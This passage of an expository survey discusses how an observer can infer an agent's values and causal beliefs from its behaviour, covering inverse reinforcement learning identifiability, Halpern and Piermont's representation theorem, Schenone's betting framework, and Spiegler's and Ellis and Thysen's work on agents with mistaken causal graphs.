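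This evidence shows that the sensible explanation is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the degenerate pairs. If human behaviour comes from something like beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning, describing those may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each contains the policy. An argument similar to the conjecture's would suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, since one could start from nothing and have a single enormous law that lists everything that happens. Most people would take that as a reason to doubt the argument.

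The opposite pair is harder to dismiss. Suppose its minus signs make its program two bits longer than the sensible pair's. The standard way of turning length into probability halves the weight for each extra bit, so the sensible pair is only four times as probable, which is weak protection against getting all of someone's values backwards.

### What an observer has to add

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and every way of narrowing the set of explanations uses some. Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that nobody can know what anyone wants.

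The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the agent. This excludes agents who don't care what they do and agents who tend to choose what they value least. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how economists arrived at nearly the same formula from a different assumption. An agent that maximises its reward almost always has one best action in each situation, yet people in the records act differently in what look like identical situations. Economists therefore suppose that the agent sees something the observer does not. If the trustees fund training one year in five, a computer scientist may treat those years as slips, while an economist assumes that the trustees had a reason.

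Neither version handles repeated mistakes well, because the observer then takes them for preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward function goes wrong. Even a correct model may not be enough. Economists usually assume that each further year of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, but people seem to mind the first stretch of waiting more than later ones. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the behaviour of agents that weigh delay this way generally does not reveal enough about the reward function to identify their best policy.

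A bias can help an observer infer an agent's values if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes that it might go for. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell from its move which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the agent is an optimist can tell. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming a bias. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the method needed an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by far more than learning improved it.

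Inferences about values also depend on assumptions when people compare options instead of acting. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two short clips of a car. In one, it is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes the wall with a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip. An observer who assumes that people count only what happens during each clip would have to conclude that they don't mind scrapes, or even like them. If people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that the first assumption does not guarantee this in several kinds of cases. The second assumption also predicted people's real comparisons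 better in a simple grid-world task.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, hopes that a few labelled examples, such as "the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias", might be enough for an algorithm to learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. But he also describes a pessimistic case, in which some biases are more like tastes than like other biases, so a few examples do not separate biases from tastes. The algorithm could then treat the whole of psychology as a record of what psychologists write, without learning from it what a preference is. Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. This assumes that the same beliefs and preferences underlie both, and that only the biases differ.

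Rational agents with opposite values can make the same choice if their beliefs also differ. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has nothing better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. Reading the procedure she follows might show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would need to know what each part of the procedure represents, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

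An observer can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing which account of its beliefs and values is true. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in a new situation, given every model of the world that fits its past behaviour. Accounts B and V both predict that the trustees would keep paying stipends if training became more expensive and nothing else changed, so a ministry that only wants to know whether the stipends would continue in that case does not have to find out which account is true.

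## What can a complete ranking of interventions reveal?

Accounts B and V both explain why the trustees pay stipends, but they imply different preferences between options the trustees have never been offered. Suppose someone could put a child in a classroom where she would learn nothing. Under account V, the trustees would rather have her there than at home, because they value attendance, while under account B they would have no preference. An observer who knew how the trustees ranked every intervention, including impossible ones like this, could tell the two accounts apart. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* (2024), the published version of *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont work out what else such a ranking would reveal.

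### What the agent ranks

A primitive intervention sets zero or more variables inside the model, for example do(S = 1) or do(S = 1, A = 0). If it sets none, the agent does nothing. A conditional intervention has the form "if this holds, do I, otherwise do J", where I and J may contain further conditions. The agent can set only inside variables, but conditions can also involve outside ones. For example, a company that borrows can adopt the rule "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow $1,000,000". Conditions refer to the variables' values before the intervention.

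The observer has the agent's ranking of all these interventions. I ≽ J means that the agent finds I at least as good as J, and I ∼ J means that it is indifferent. The aim is to find a causal model, a probability p(c) for each context c, and a utility U for each complete description of the world, which lists the values of all the variables, inside and outside. Scoring a conditional intervention takes one extra step. Before overriding any equations, we solve them to see how things stand if nobody intervenes, and look up which primitive intervention the rule prescribes there. The model, probabilities and utility represent the ranking if

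I ≽ J exactly when Σ p(c) × U(result of I in c) ≥ Σ p(c) × U(result of J in c).

In Halpern and Piermont's main example, the agent is the Federal Reserve and each variable is either low (0) or high (1). The Fed believes that inflation = 1 − rate and employment = 1 − rate × (1 − growth), so a high interest rate always keeps inflation low, and lowers employment only when growth is low. Its utility is 2 × employment − inflation. A low rate therefore gives a utility of 1 whatever growth is, while a high rate gives 2 if growth is high and 0 if growth is low. If the Fed gives high growth a probability of g, a high rate has an expected utility of 2g, so the Fed prefers it to a low rate only if g is above a half. The rule "if growth is high, set a high rate, otherwise a low one" has an expected utility of 1 + g, which is higher than either fixed rate gives whenever the Fed is unsure about growth.

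### Reading causes from indifference

That calculation goes from beliefs and values to a ranking. To go the other way, the observer asks whether a second intervention would add anything to a first. If the trustees believe that a stipend puts the child in school, then paying the stipend and also taking the child to school is no better or worse for them than just paying it. Halpern and Piermont use this in reverse. Let w be a complete description of how things stand before anyone intervenes. If

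(if w, do(Y = y, Z = z)) ∼ (if w, do(Y = y)),

they treat the agent as believing that, starting from w, setting Y to y brings about Z = z. For short, we can write do(Y = y) ⇝ Z = z.

Suppose we leave out teacher training and use only the chain S → A → L in a single context. The trustees believe that A = S and L = A, and that without the foundation the child gets no stipend, stays at home and learns nothing. Their utility is 10L + 3A − S. The table shows what some comparisons would reveal. The observer sees only whether the trustees are indifferent, not the utilities.

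| First intervention | Second intervention | Utilities | What the trustees believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(S = 1) | do(S = 1, A = 1) | 12 / 12 | A stipend brings the child to school |
| do(S = 1) | do(S = 1, A = 0) | 12 / −1 | A stipend does not leave the child at home |
| do(S = 1) | do(S = 1, L = 1) | 12 / 12 | A stipend leads to learning |
| do(S = 1, A = 0) | do(S = 1, A = 0, L = 0) | −1 / −1 | A child who is kept at home learns nothing, even with a stipend |
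| do(A = 1) | do(A = 1, L = 1) | 13 / 13 | A child at school learns, even without a stipend |
| do(L = 1) | do(L = 1, A = 0) | 10 / 10 | Learning does not bring a child to school |

If the observer knew only that stipends lead to attendance and to learning, the trustees might think the money causes each separately. The comparison with the child kept at home rules this out, because the stipend then produces no learning. The last two comparisons show the direction of the arrow between A and L.

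The method uses only the agent's indifferences, so it does not matter whether the agent picks the best option or the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pair, in which someone wants the reverse of what they seem to want and always acts against their own wishes, has the same indifferences as the sensible pair. In that case, the observer would get the trustees' values backwards but still recover the right equations.

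### Five axioms

Not every ranking comes from a causal model. Halpern and Piermont give five axioms that a ranking should satisfy. One of them, model uniqueness, uses null descriptions. A description w is null if the agent does not care what a rule prescribes in w, so that (if w, I) ∼ (if w, J) for every I and J. Unless the agent is indifferent between all interventions, this amounts to giving w zero probability of being true.

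The first axiom, cancellation, comes from earlier work by Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Halpern. Take two lists of interventions, I₁, …, Iₙ and J₁, …, Jₙ, which prescribe the same primitive interventions in every description w, counting repeats. Then

if Iᵢ ≽ Jᵢ for every i below n, then Jₙ ≽ Iₙ.

Since the lists offer the same things overall, the agent cannot prefer the first list at every position. For example, let I₁ be "stipends where schools are good, training where they are poor" and I₂ the reverse. Let J₁ be stipends everywhere and J₂ training everywhere. For each kind of school, both lists offer stipends once and training once. Trustees who prefer any conditional programme to any unconditional one, perhaps because conditional programmes look more careful, would rank I₁ above J₁ and I₂ above J₂, which violates cancellation. The axiom also implies that preferences are transitive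 and that the agent is indifferent between two rules that always prescribe the same thing.

Model uniqueness requires that

for each context c, at most one description w that agrees with c is not null.

If the agent is certain of the equations, the context determines everything else. Trustees who are certain of them would expect two children whose households and schools are alike in every outside variable to be either both at school or both at home. Trustees violate the axiom if they care what the rule prescribes for such a child both when she is already at school and when she is at home. They must think either is possible, so they are unsure what determines attendance.

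Definiteness requires every intervention to have a definite effect on every other variable:

for every w, every do(Y = y) and every other inside variable X, there is some x with do(Y = y) ⇝ X = x.

Trustees who think a stipend brings this child to school half the time violate it. They rank do(S = 1) below do(S = 1, A = 1) and above do(S = 1, A = 0), so neither value of A leaves them indifferent. The observer can fix this by adding an outside variable for whether the stipend works on the child. Trustees who object to compulsion are a harder case. They rank do(S = 1) above both do(S = 1, A = 1) and do(S = 1, A = 0), because they do not want a family to be forced to do even what it would have done anyway. A utility over outcomes cannot represent this preference unless one of the variables records the compulsion.

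Centeredness rules out side effects from interventions that leave things as they are. If w already contains Y = y and X = x, then

do(Y = y) ⇝ X = x.

Suppose a child attends school and learns. Trustees who think she would stop learning if ordered to attend violate this axiom, because the order sets A to the value it already has.

Recursivity concerns cycles. X is affected by Z if, for some w and some intervention on other variables, setting Z as well changes which values of X pass the indifference test. The axiom requires that

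the relation "is affected by" contains no cycle.

Trustees who think that attendance makes children learn, and that learning makes them want to attend, violate it.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 states that a ranking satisfies the five axioms if and only if some causal model, probability over contexts and utility represent it. It also states that the causal model is unique in every context the agent considers possible if the ranking satisfies strong definiteness. This stronger version of definiteness requires that exactly one value x passes the test do(Y = y) ⇝ X = x whenever w is not null.

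In Theorem 2, a representation is identifiable if every other representation of the same ranking agrees with it, in those contexts, about what would hold after each intervention. By the theorem, a representation is identifiable if and only if the ranking satisfies strong definiteness.

The proof uses an older account of "what if" statements, by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, "if families got stipends, children would attend" is true if children attend in the world closest to ours in which families get stipends. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, had already proved a representation theorem that uses closest worlds instead of equations. Halpern and Piermont use the agent's indifferences to order worlds by closeness, then turn that order into equations.

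1. List the variables so that causes come before effects, with the outside variables first. Recursivity makes this possible.
2. For each starting description w, order the other descriptions by how close they are to w. A description that agrees with w further down the list is closer. If two descriptions depart from w at the same variable, find the first variable on which they differ from each other. The closer one is the one whose value there passes the indifference test, given the values of the earlier variables. If both values pass, a fixed but arbitrary rule decides.
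3. Show that the agent is indifferent between do(Y = y) and setting every inside variable to its value in the closest description with Y = y. With cancellation, Bjorndahl and Halpern's construction then supplies a probability and a utility.
4. Use model uniqueness to find the one starting description for each possible context. Then go down the list and define each variable's equation by the value it takes in the closest description once the earlier variables are set.

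In the chain, the starting description is S = 0, A = 0, L = 0. The closest description with S = 1 has all three variables at 1, because after do(S = 1), A = 1 passes the test and A = 0 does not, and with A at 1, L = 1 passes as well. The closest description with A = 1 keeps S at 0, because S comes earlier in the list, so the trustees do not infer from do(A = 1) that someone must have paid a stipend. "Closest" therefore means what the agent expects to follow, which need not be what changes least.

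### Links that leave no trace

Suppose stipends raise shop sales (F) in the district, but the trustees do not care about shops. Two causal models both start with S = 0 and F = 0 and differ only in their equation for F. One has F = S, and the other has F = 0, so that sales never rise. Since nothing the trustees care about depends on F, each intervention has the same expected utility in both models. Even a complete ranking therefore cannot show whether the trustees foresee the effect on shops or have never thought about it. Strong definiteness fails because both F = 0 and F = 1 pass the test after do(S = 1).

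Halpern and Piermont's own example has one outside variable U, which is 0 or 1, and one inside variable X. In one model X = U, and in the other X = 2U. The agent values X = 1 and X = 2 equally, so it would not mind which equation held. But the agent is also certain that U = 0, and the two equations differ only when U = 1. The example therefore illustrates another gap, which strong definiteness cannot close, because a ranking provides no information about contexts that the agent rules out.

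Strong definiteness is very demanding because it also applies when an intervention fixes every variable but one. Suppose the trustees want only to save money and have children learn, with utility 10L − S. Once S and L are fixed, they do not care whether the child attends, so A = 0 and A = 1 both pass. With two-valued variables, the condition holds only if the agent cares at least slightly about each variable for its own sake, not purely as a means.

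These trustees are a counterexample to the "if" half of Theorem 1, under which every ranking with a representation satisfies the axioms. In their model, attendance affects learning, but learning does not affect attendance. They are indifferent between do(L = 1) and do(L = 1, A = 1), because attendance no longer matters to them once the child has learned. They are not indifferent between doing nothing and do(A = 1), because attendance would lead to learning. Setting L therefore changes which values of A pass the test, so attendance is affected by learning under Halpern and Piermont's definition. Learning is also affected by attendance, which makes a cycle, so the trustees violate recursivity even though an acyclic model represents their ranking. The example does not affect Halpern and Piermont's proof, which derives the representation from the axioms.

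The same trustees show that identification does not require strong definiteness. Because they care about both S and L, an observer can infer from their ranking what every intervention does to those two variables. Setting A changes L, so in an acyclic model A cannot depend on L and can depend only on S. Since do(S = 1) leads to learning while do(S = 1, A = 0) does not, the stipend must raise attendance, and the observer recovers the whole chain. Adding even a tiny preference for attendance would make all the axioms hold. A ranking can therefore reveal variables that the agent values only as means, but not side effects such as shop sales.

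### Probabilities and utilities stay open

The uniqueness in Theorem 1 applies only to the causal model. Because no intervention changes the context, an observer can raise the probability of one context and scale down the utilities within it without changing the ranking, as in the earlier example of good and poor schools. The ranking shows which contexts the agent considers possible, but the observer cannot infer how probable the agent thinks they are without assuming that the same result is worth the same in each.

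The numbers in the utility function are also uncertain because the variables have finitely many values, so the ranking contains only finitely many comparisons. With a single context, the ranking reveals only the order in which the agent prefers the outcomes, and any three numbers in the same order could replace 13, 12 and 10. With several contexts, conditional interventions that trade a gain in one for a loss in another narrow the range of possible numbers, but they usually don't fix the utilities up to a zero point and a unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could do this because their agents ranked lotteries with every possible probability.

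Halpern and Piermont's published theorem covers only an agent that is certain of one causal model, although *Unintended Consequences*, which they wrote with Marie-Louise Vierø, describes it as recovering an agent's belief over causal models. Halpern and Piermont conjecture that a version without model uniqueness would allow for uncertainty about the equations, but they have not proved it and expect to need a different proof.

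They do offer a way round the restriction, which is the extra outside variable described earlier. If the Fed doubts that interest rates affect inflation, the new variable V acts as a switch:

inflation = 1 − rate × V

A high rate holds inflation down when V = 1 and has no effect on it when V = 0. Halpern and Piermont admit that this may not suit applications where the list of variables is fixed in advance.

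The switch also makes the agent's confidence in a causal model as hard to identify as any other probability of a context. Trustees who are 50% sure that stipends work and trustees who are 80% sure can rank the interventions identically if the second group values the same results differently depending on whether stipends work. It would be odd to value learning that way, so assuming equal utilities across contexts is easier to defend here than for good and poor schools, where learning to read may be worth more in one than in the other.

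### Bets on what follows

Side effects go unnoticed because the agent has nothing to gain or lose from them. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, changes this by having the agent bet money. The agent first chooses a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the rest alone, and then chooses a bet on the rest. The data are its preferences over all such pairs of a policy and a bet.

In Schenone's example, an econometrician called Alex studies the earnings of Mr Kane. One bet pays Alex $1 if Kane earns more than $100,000 a year and costs her $1 otherwise, and a second bet reverses these payoffs. Alex may prefer the first bet if she learns that Kane chose to get a college degree, which suggests ability, but the second if someone forced him to get one. Her choice when the degree is forced reveals what she expects an intervention to do.

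By Schenone's definition, one variable causes another if intervening to change the first changes the agent's bets on the second while interventions hold all the other variables fixed. Trustees who believe in the chain S → A → L would bet differently on learning with and without stipends. But if an intervention fixed attendance, the trustees' bets on learning would no longer depend on the stipend, so they do not treat stipends as a direct cause of learning.

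Schenone assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in its bets after every policy, that the policy does not change what money is worth to it, and that every combination of values has some probability. The list of variables must also be complete. Once interventions fix everything except a cause and its effect, seeing the cause take a value and setting it to that value must lead to the same bets on the effect. A household characteristic that affects both who gets stipends and who attends therefore has to be on the list. Four axioms then connect the agent's causes with its probabilities:

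- Causes do not form cycles.
- A variable's causes always carry information about it. Whichever of them the agent has already observed or set, it would pay something to learn the rest.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, then neither tells the agent anything about the other once it knows the causes of both.
- Once the agent knows the values of all of a variable's causes, it does not matter whether it observed them or set them.

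Schenone defends the ban on cycles against two apparent counterexamples. Speed, distance and time determine one another, but speed is defined by the other two, so it should not be a separate variable. Supply and demand determine price and quantity together, but the equilibrium equations describe only where a market settles and omit the process that leads there.

With the background assumptions, the first three axioms hold exactly when an acyclic graph represents the agent's preferences. Its arrows run from cause to effect, and it captures which variables are independent in the agent's beliefs, both without interventions and after each of them. There is only one such graph. With the fourth axiom, the observer can also calculate the agent's beliefs about interventions from its ordinary beliefs. If household circumstances H affect who gets stipends and who attends, the trustees' belief about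 paying everyone must be

P(A = 1 | do(S = 1)) = Σ P(H = h) × P(A = 1 | S = 1, H = h),

where the sum runs over all kinds of household h. This is useful because the bets on the right-hand side require no intervention.

Unlike Halpern and Piermont's ranking, bets can reveal beliefs about shop sales. They do not reveal whether the trustees want children to learn, because Schenone's representation includes utility only for money. As with the peso trader, the probabilities inferred from the bets also depend on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same whatever happens.

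A graph with probabilities also contains less detail than a set of equations. Suppose the trustees think either that half of the children would attend only with a stipend and the other half only without one, or that stipends affect nobody and half of the children attend anyway. Attendance is 50% with or without a stipend in both cases, so the trustees would make the same bets on attendance under either belief unless the type of child is itself a variable. In Halpern and Piermont's framework, the type of child belongs to the context, and trustees with the first belief would value a rule that pays only the children who respond well.

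### Instructions that leave the details open

Halpern and Piermont allow only interventions that set variables to exact values. In Bjorndahl and Halpern's earlier framework, the agent ranks instructions to make a statement true, and any statement is allowed. An instruction such as "see to it that the child attends or learns" leaves open whether the child attends, learns or does both. The agent's preferences reveal which world it believes would result.

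In one example, a policymaker compares raising the minimum wage to $15 with doing nothing. Everyone agrees that the minimum wage will be $15 afterwards, but some people expect businesses to close or machines to replace workers. The framework treats this as a disagreement about which world with a $15 minimum wage is closest to the current one. It also allows an agent to react differently to two descriptions of the same policy, such as "every citizen is paid at least $15" and "every employer must pay at least $15". Savage's framework defines an action by its results in each state, so two descriptions with the same results count as a single action.

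Bjorndahl and Halpern also do not assume a list of states and outcomes that the agent might not recognise. They construct the states together with the closeness order, probabilities and utilities. The drawback is that the result contains no equations. A closeness order can represent what the trustees expect from a stipend without showing whether the stipend works through attendance.

| | What the agent ranks | What the observer recovers | What the method does not provide |
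|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Piermont | Conditional interventions on the inside variables | Equations, with the order of outcomes in each possible context | Links to side effects, and the probabilities of contexts |
| Schenone | Policies combined with bets on the remaining variables | A causal graph, with probabilities after each policy | Values other than money |
| Bjorndahl and Halpern | Instructions to make a statement true, possibly with conditions | Possible worlds, their closeness, probabilities and utilities | Equations or a causal graph |

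The frameworks also differ when an agent acts more than once. In a causal model, do(S = 1) followed by do(T = 1) has the same result as the reverse order, since each intervention replaces a different equation. In the closest-worlds framework, the order can matter, because moving to a new world changes which other worlds are close. In *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023), Bjorndahl and Halpern extend their representation theorem to sequences of actions. Halpern and Piermont have no such theorem for causal models.

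As written, a plan such as "pay stipends, and if attendance then passes 80%, train teachers" is therefore outside the framework, because its condition refers to the situation after the first intervention. An agent that is certain of the equations can replace the condition with a list of the contexts in which stipends would raise attendance above 80%. But to write that list, the observer would have to know the agent's equations, which the ranking was meant to reveal.

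### Could anyone collect the ranking?

Ambuehl and colleagues' objection that there are too many choices applies even to the three-variable chain. In a single context, a rule assigns one of 27 primitive interventions to each of 8 descriptions, so there are 27⁸ (about 280 billion) rules to rank.

An observer who wants only the equations, and will assume the axioms and strong definiteness, needs far fewer comparisons. For each of the three variables, and each of the four ways to set the other two, one comparison shows which value the variable takes. That makes 12 comparisons per context. With ten variables it would be 5,120, which is too many for a trustee but not for a computer program. The complete ranking is needed mainly to test the axioms, so an observer who does without it must assume that the agent acts on a single acyclic model.

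Indifference is also hard to observe, because someone who has to choose between two equally good options picks one, just as they would if it were slightly better. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, an indifferent agent should choose each option about half the time, but distinguishing 50% from 52% takes roughly 2,500 choices. With two-valued variables, the observer can instead look for the value that makes a clear difference to the agent and infer that the agent expects the other one. If the trustees plainly dislike adding A = 0 to a stipend, they must expect A = 1.

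More choices would not help with interventions that nobody can make, such as do(L = 1). Some of the conditions are equally unrealistic. A rule that begins "if the parents care about schooling" is of no use to someone who cannot find out whether they do, and trustees who are unsure whether stipends work cannot follow a rule that begins "if stipends work". In Schenone's framework, the agent has to bet on what would follow from policies that nobody will adopt, so no one can settle the bets.

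For these comparisons the observer has to ask the trustees what they would prefer, so the evidence is testimony instead of behaviour. Asking them directly whether stipends raise attendance would be quicker. The advantage of a ranking is that inconsistent answers may violate an axiom, which would show that something is wrong. But trustees who answer insincerely can still satisfy all five axioms if they are careful.

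Schenone accepts that the set-up may be hard to test on people in a laboratory, but intends the agent to be an econometric model rather than a person. Such a model can be used to calculate the consequences of a hypothetical policy as easily as those of a real one. The axioms are standards for building the model, and Schenone treats whether real people follow them as a separate question.

For human agents, the theorems are more useful as a limit on what behaviour can show. If two pairs of beliefs and values produce the same complete ranking, an observer cannot tell them apart from any record of actual choices between interventions, as long as the agent chooses by that ranking. The foundation's real options reveal much less than this limit allows. It can pay stipends or train teachers, but it cannot carry out do(S = 1, A = 1), so the observer cannot make even the first comparison in the chain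 from its choices.

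## What if the agent's causal beliefs are wrong or still changing?

A complete ranking of interventions would show what an agent believes when it ranks them, but not how it formed those beliefs or whether they will change. The foundation's trustees presumably learn about stipends from attendance records and test results, which depend partly on the programmes they have already paid for. If their beliefs are wrong, an observer can easily mistake the error for a preference.

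### Reading correct data through a wrong graph

Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, describes an agent that has accurate data but interprets them through a causal graph that may be wrong. The graph determines which variables the agent treats as direct causes of which, and the agent takes the strength of each link from the data. Trustees with the chain S → A → L (stipends, attendance, learning) would believe

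P(S, A, L) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(L | A).

Each factor on the right is a true frequency, but the product can still be wrong. If stipends also help children learn by feeding them, the trustees will miss this effect, because they never compare attending children with and without stipends.

Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, works through an example in which the agent reverses an arrow. A dieter decides each day whether to take a supplement (D = 1). He is in good health (G = 1) half the time, whatever he takes. An abnormal level of some chemical in his blood (C = 1) is a symptom of poor health, but the supplement masks it, so the level is abnormal only when he is unwell and has not taken the supplement. Good health is worth 1 to him and the supplement costs k. He should never buy it, but he mistakes the symptom for the cause:

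True graph: D → C ← G
Dieter's graph: D → C → G

His prediction is therefore

believed P(G = 1 | do(D = d)) = Σ P(C = c | D = d) × P(G = 1 | C = c),

where the sum runs over the two chemical levels. Let r be the share of days on which he takes the supplement. The level is normal whenever he is healthy, and also when he is unwell but has taken it, so P(G = 1 | C = 0) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5r) = 1 / (1 + r). He is never healthy when the level is abnormal. With the supplement the level is always normal, so he predicts good health with probability 1 / (1 + r). Without it the level is normal only half the time, which halves his prediction.

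| Share of days he takes it | Predicted chance of good health: with / without | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the supplement costs 0.4, he settles into taking it on a quarter of days. The more often he takes it, the less it seems to be worth, and at a quarter of days its apparent value equals its cost. For any cost k between 0.25 and 0.5, he takes it on a share (1 − 2k) / 2k of days. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, because the agent's choices produce data that justify those same choices when the agent interprets the data through its graph.

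The dieter's records contradict his graph. When the chemical level is normal, he is always healthy if he hasn't taken the supplement and healthy only half the time if he has, whereas his graph implies no difference. Spiegler suggests that he may miss this because the graph draws his attention to other correlations, or because he can't easily get data on supplements and health together. His average forecast doesn't reveal the error either, because the two predictions in each row, weighted by how often he takes each action, average to the correct value of 0.5. Spiegler (2016), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, proves that forecasts avoid systematic bias in this way if and only if the graph is perfect, meaning that whenever two variables directly cause a third, one of the two also directly causes the other.

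An observer who assumed that the dieter had correct beliefs would conclude that he wants a normal chemical level for its own sake. The supplement lowers the chance of an abnormal level by 0.5, so a cost of 0.4 would leave him indifferent if he valued a normal level at 0.8. Raising the cost slightly would distinguish the two explanations, at least if he makes no random errors. At a cost of 0.45, someone who valued a normal level at 0.8 would stop taking the supplement, while Spiegler's dieter would cut back to taking it one day in nine.

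Spiegler (2014), in an earlier version of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, gives a government the same mistaken pattern of beliefs. Spending has no effect on growth, and public debt is high only when the government spends heavily and growth is low, but the government thinks that debt causes low growth. Suppose it values high growth at 1 and social programmes at 0.2. If it has almost always chosen austerity, it will expect heavy spending to cut the chance of high growth from 0.5 to 0.25, so it will stay with austerity. An observer who assumed the government knew that spending doesn't affect growth could explain its austerity only by supposing that it disliked social programmes.

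### When a wrong graph does no harm

Some errors in a graph never affect the agent's choices. In his 2014 version, Spiegler points out that adding arrows to the true graph cannot bias beliefs, because with enough data the agent will find that the extra links have no strength. Leaving arrows out can be harmless too, depending on what the agent wants. Ambuehl and colleagues report Spiegler's exact condition for an agent that sets one variable and observes nothing beforehand. It predicts the results it cares about correctly, whatever the true frequencies, if and only if its graph, or one that implies the same independences, meets two requirements:

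- The action and all the results the agent cares about are directly linked to one another.
- No other variable causes any of them.

In the chain S → A → L, stipends and attendance meet both requirements, so trustees who want attendance will predict it correctly even if they are wrong about how children learn. Trustees who want learning may predict it incorrectly from the same graph, because stipends and learning have no direct link.

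Long causal chains can badly mislead an agent. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a result by Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss in which an analyst estimates the effect of salt on lifespan through blood pressure. Even if salt and lifespan are uncorrelated, the analyst can estimate a correlation as high as 0.5. With enough carefully chosen intermediate steps, the false correlation can get arbitrarily close to 1. A foundation that justifies its stipends through a long series of intermediate measures runs a similar risk.

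Research on agents with wrong causal graphs is still mostly theoretical. Ambuehl and colleagues note that economists have only begun to test the theory, and that cognitive scientists have mostly studied how people find the right causal structure.

### Inferring the graph from how an agent responds to data

If an agent interprets data through a fixed graph, an observer can change the data and see how the agent's choices change. In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen (2021) assume that the observer knows how often the agent picks each action after seeing each of many datasets. Each dataset gives the joint frequencies of past actions and all other variables. The agent cares about one variable, the outcome, and most often picks the action it predicts will have the best outcome.

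The main example is a doctor who treats Alzheimer's disease. Two kinds of protein deposit in the brain, plaques and tangles, are associated with the disease. In the doctor's records, 25% of patients without plaques have tangles, compared with 75% of patients with plaques. Among patients without tangles, 60% of those without plaques are healthy, compared with 70% of those with plaques. Among patients with tangles, the figures are 20% and 30%. One treatment almost always leaves patients without plaques, and the other almost always leaves them with plaques. The table gives the predicted chance of good health.

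| | If tangles are an effect of treatment | If tangles came before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment that leaves no plaques | ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Treatment that leaves plaques | ¼ × 0.7 + ¾ × 0.3 = 0.4 | ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5 |

Two doctors want healthy patients and have the same records. One thinks the treatment affects tangles and picks the treatment that leaves no plaques. The second thinks tangles influenced which treatment past patients received and picks the other treatment. Their choices differ only because they believe different causal graphs.

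To find the variables on the agent's causal path, the observer makes a variable independent of everything else in the data. Suppose the foundation can pay stipends monthly or yearly at the same cost. In a made-up dataset, children with monthly stipends learn far more, but attendance is unrelated to both stipends and learning. If the trustees are indifferent between the two schedules, they must think that stipends can improve learning only through attendance. To find the order of variables along a path, the observer then makes pairs of them independent. If the agent is indifferent when two variables are independent, those two are neighbours on the path.

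Ellis and Thysen prove that such choices reveal the following:

- which variable is the outcome, and its utility up to a zero point and a unit
- which variables the agent treats as confounders, meaning common causes of its past actions and of something those actions affect
- the shortest causal paths to the outcome from the action and from each confounder, where a path counts as shortest if the agent believes in no direct link that skips a step

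The theorem assumes a perfect graph, but Ellis and Thysen say the same ideas extend to other graphs with more work. Without confounders, a finite number of well-chosen datasets is enough to recover the paths.

The method can also distinguish trustees who want attendance from trustees who want learning. Both groups made the same choices about stipends earlier because attendance was worth the same to them. If new data showed no relation between attendance and learning, the trustees who want learning would stop paying stipends and the others would continue.

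### What the choices do not reveal

An agent's choices don't reveal whether it believes in a longer causal path between two variables if it also believes in a shorter one. Trustees who think that attendance improves learning both directly and through school meals will make the same choices as trustees who have never thought about meals, because the observed relation between attendance and learning already includes the effect of the meals. If the trustees care only about learning, their choices also don't reveal what they think learning causes, such as later earnings.

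We can infer even less if trustees believe that a programme affects learning both directly and through attendance. Their prediction for each programme is then just the amount of learning observed under it, so their choices give no evidence of what they think attendance does.

The same choices can also come from an agent that has no false beliefs but lacks some of the data. Ellis and Thysen show that a doctor with one dataset on treatments and plaques, and another on plaques and health, could behave exactly like a doctor who is sure that treatments work only through plaques. They mention that the American drug regulator approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced plaques, although there was limited evidence that it affected the disease. An observer could not tell from that decision alone whether the regulator had a firm theory about plaques or just lacked better evidence.

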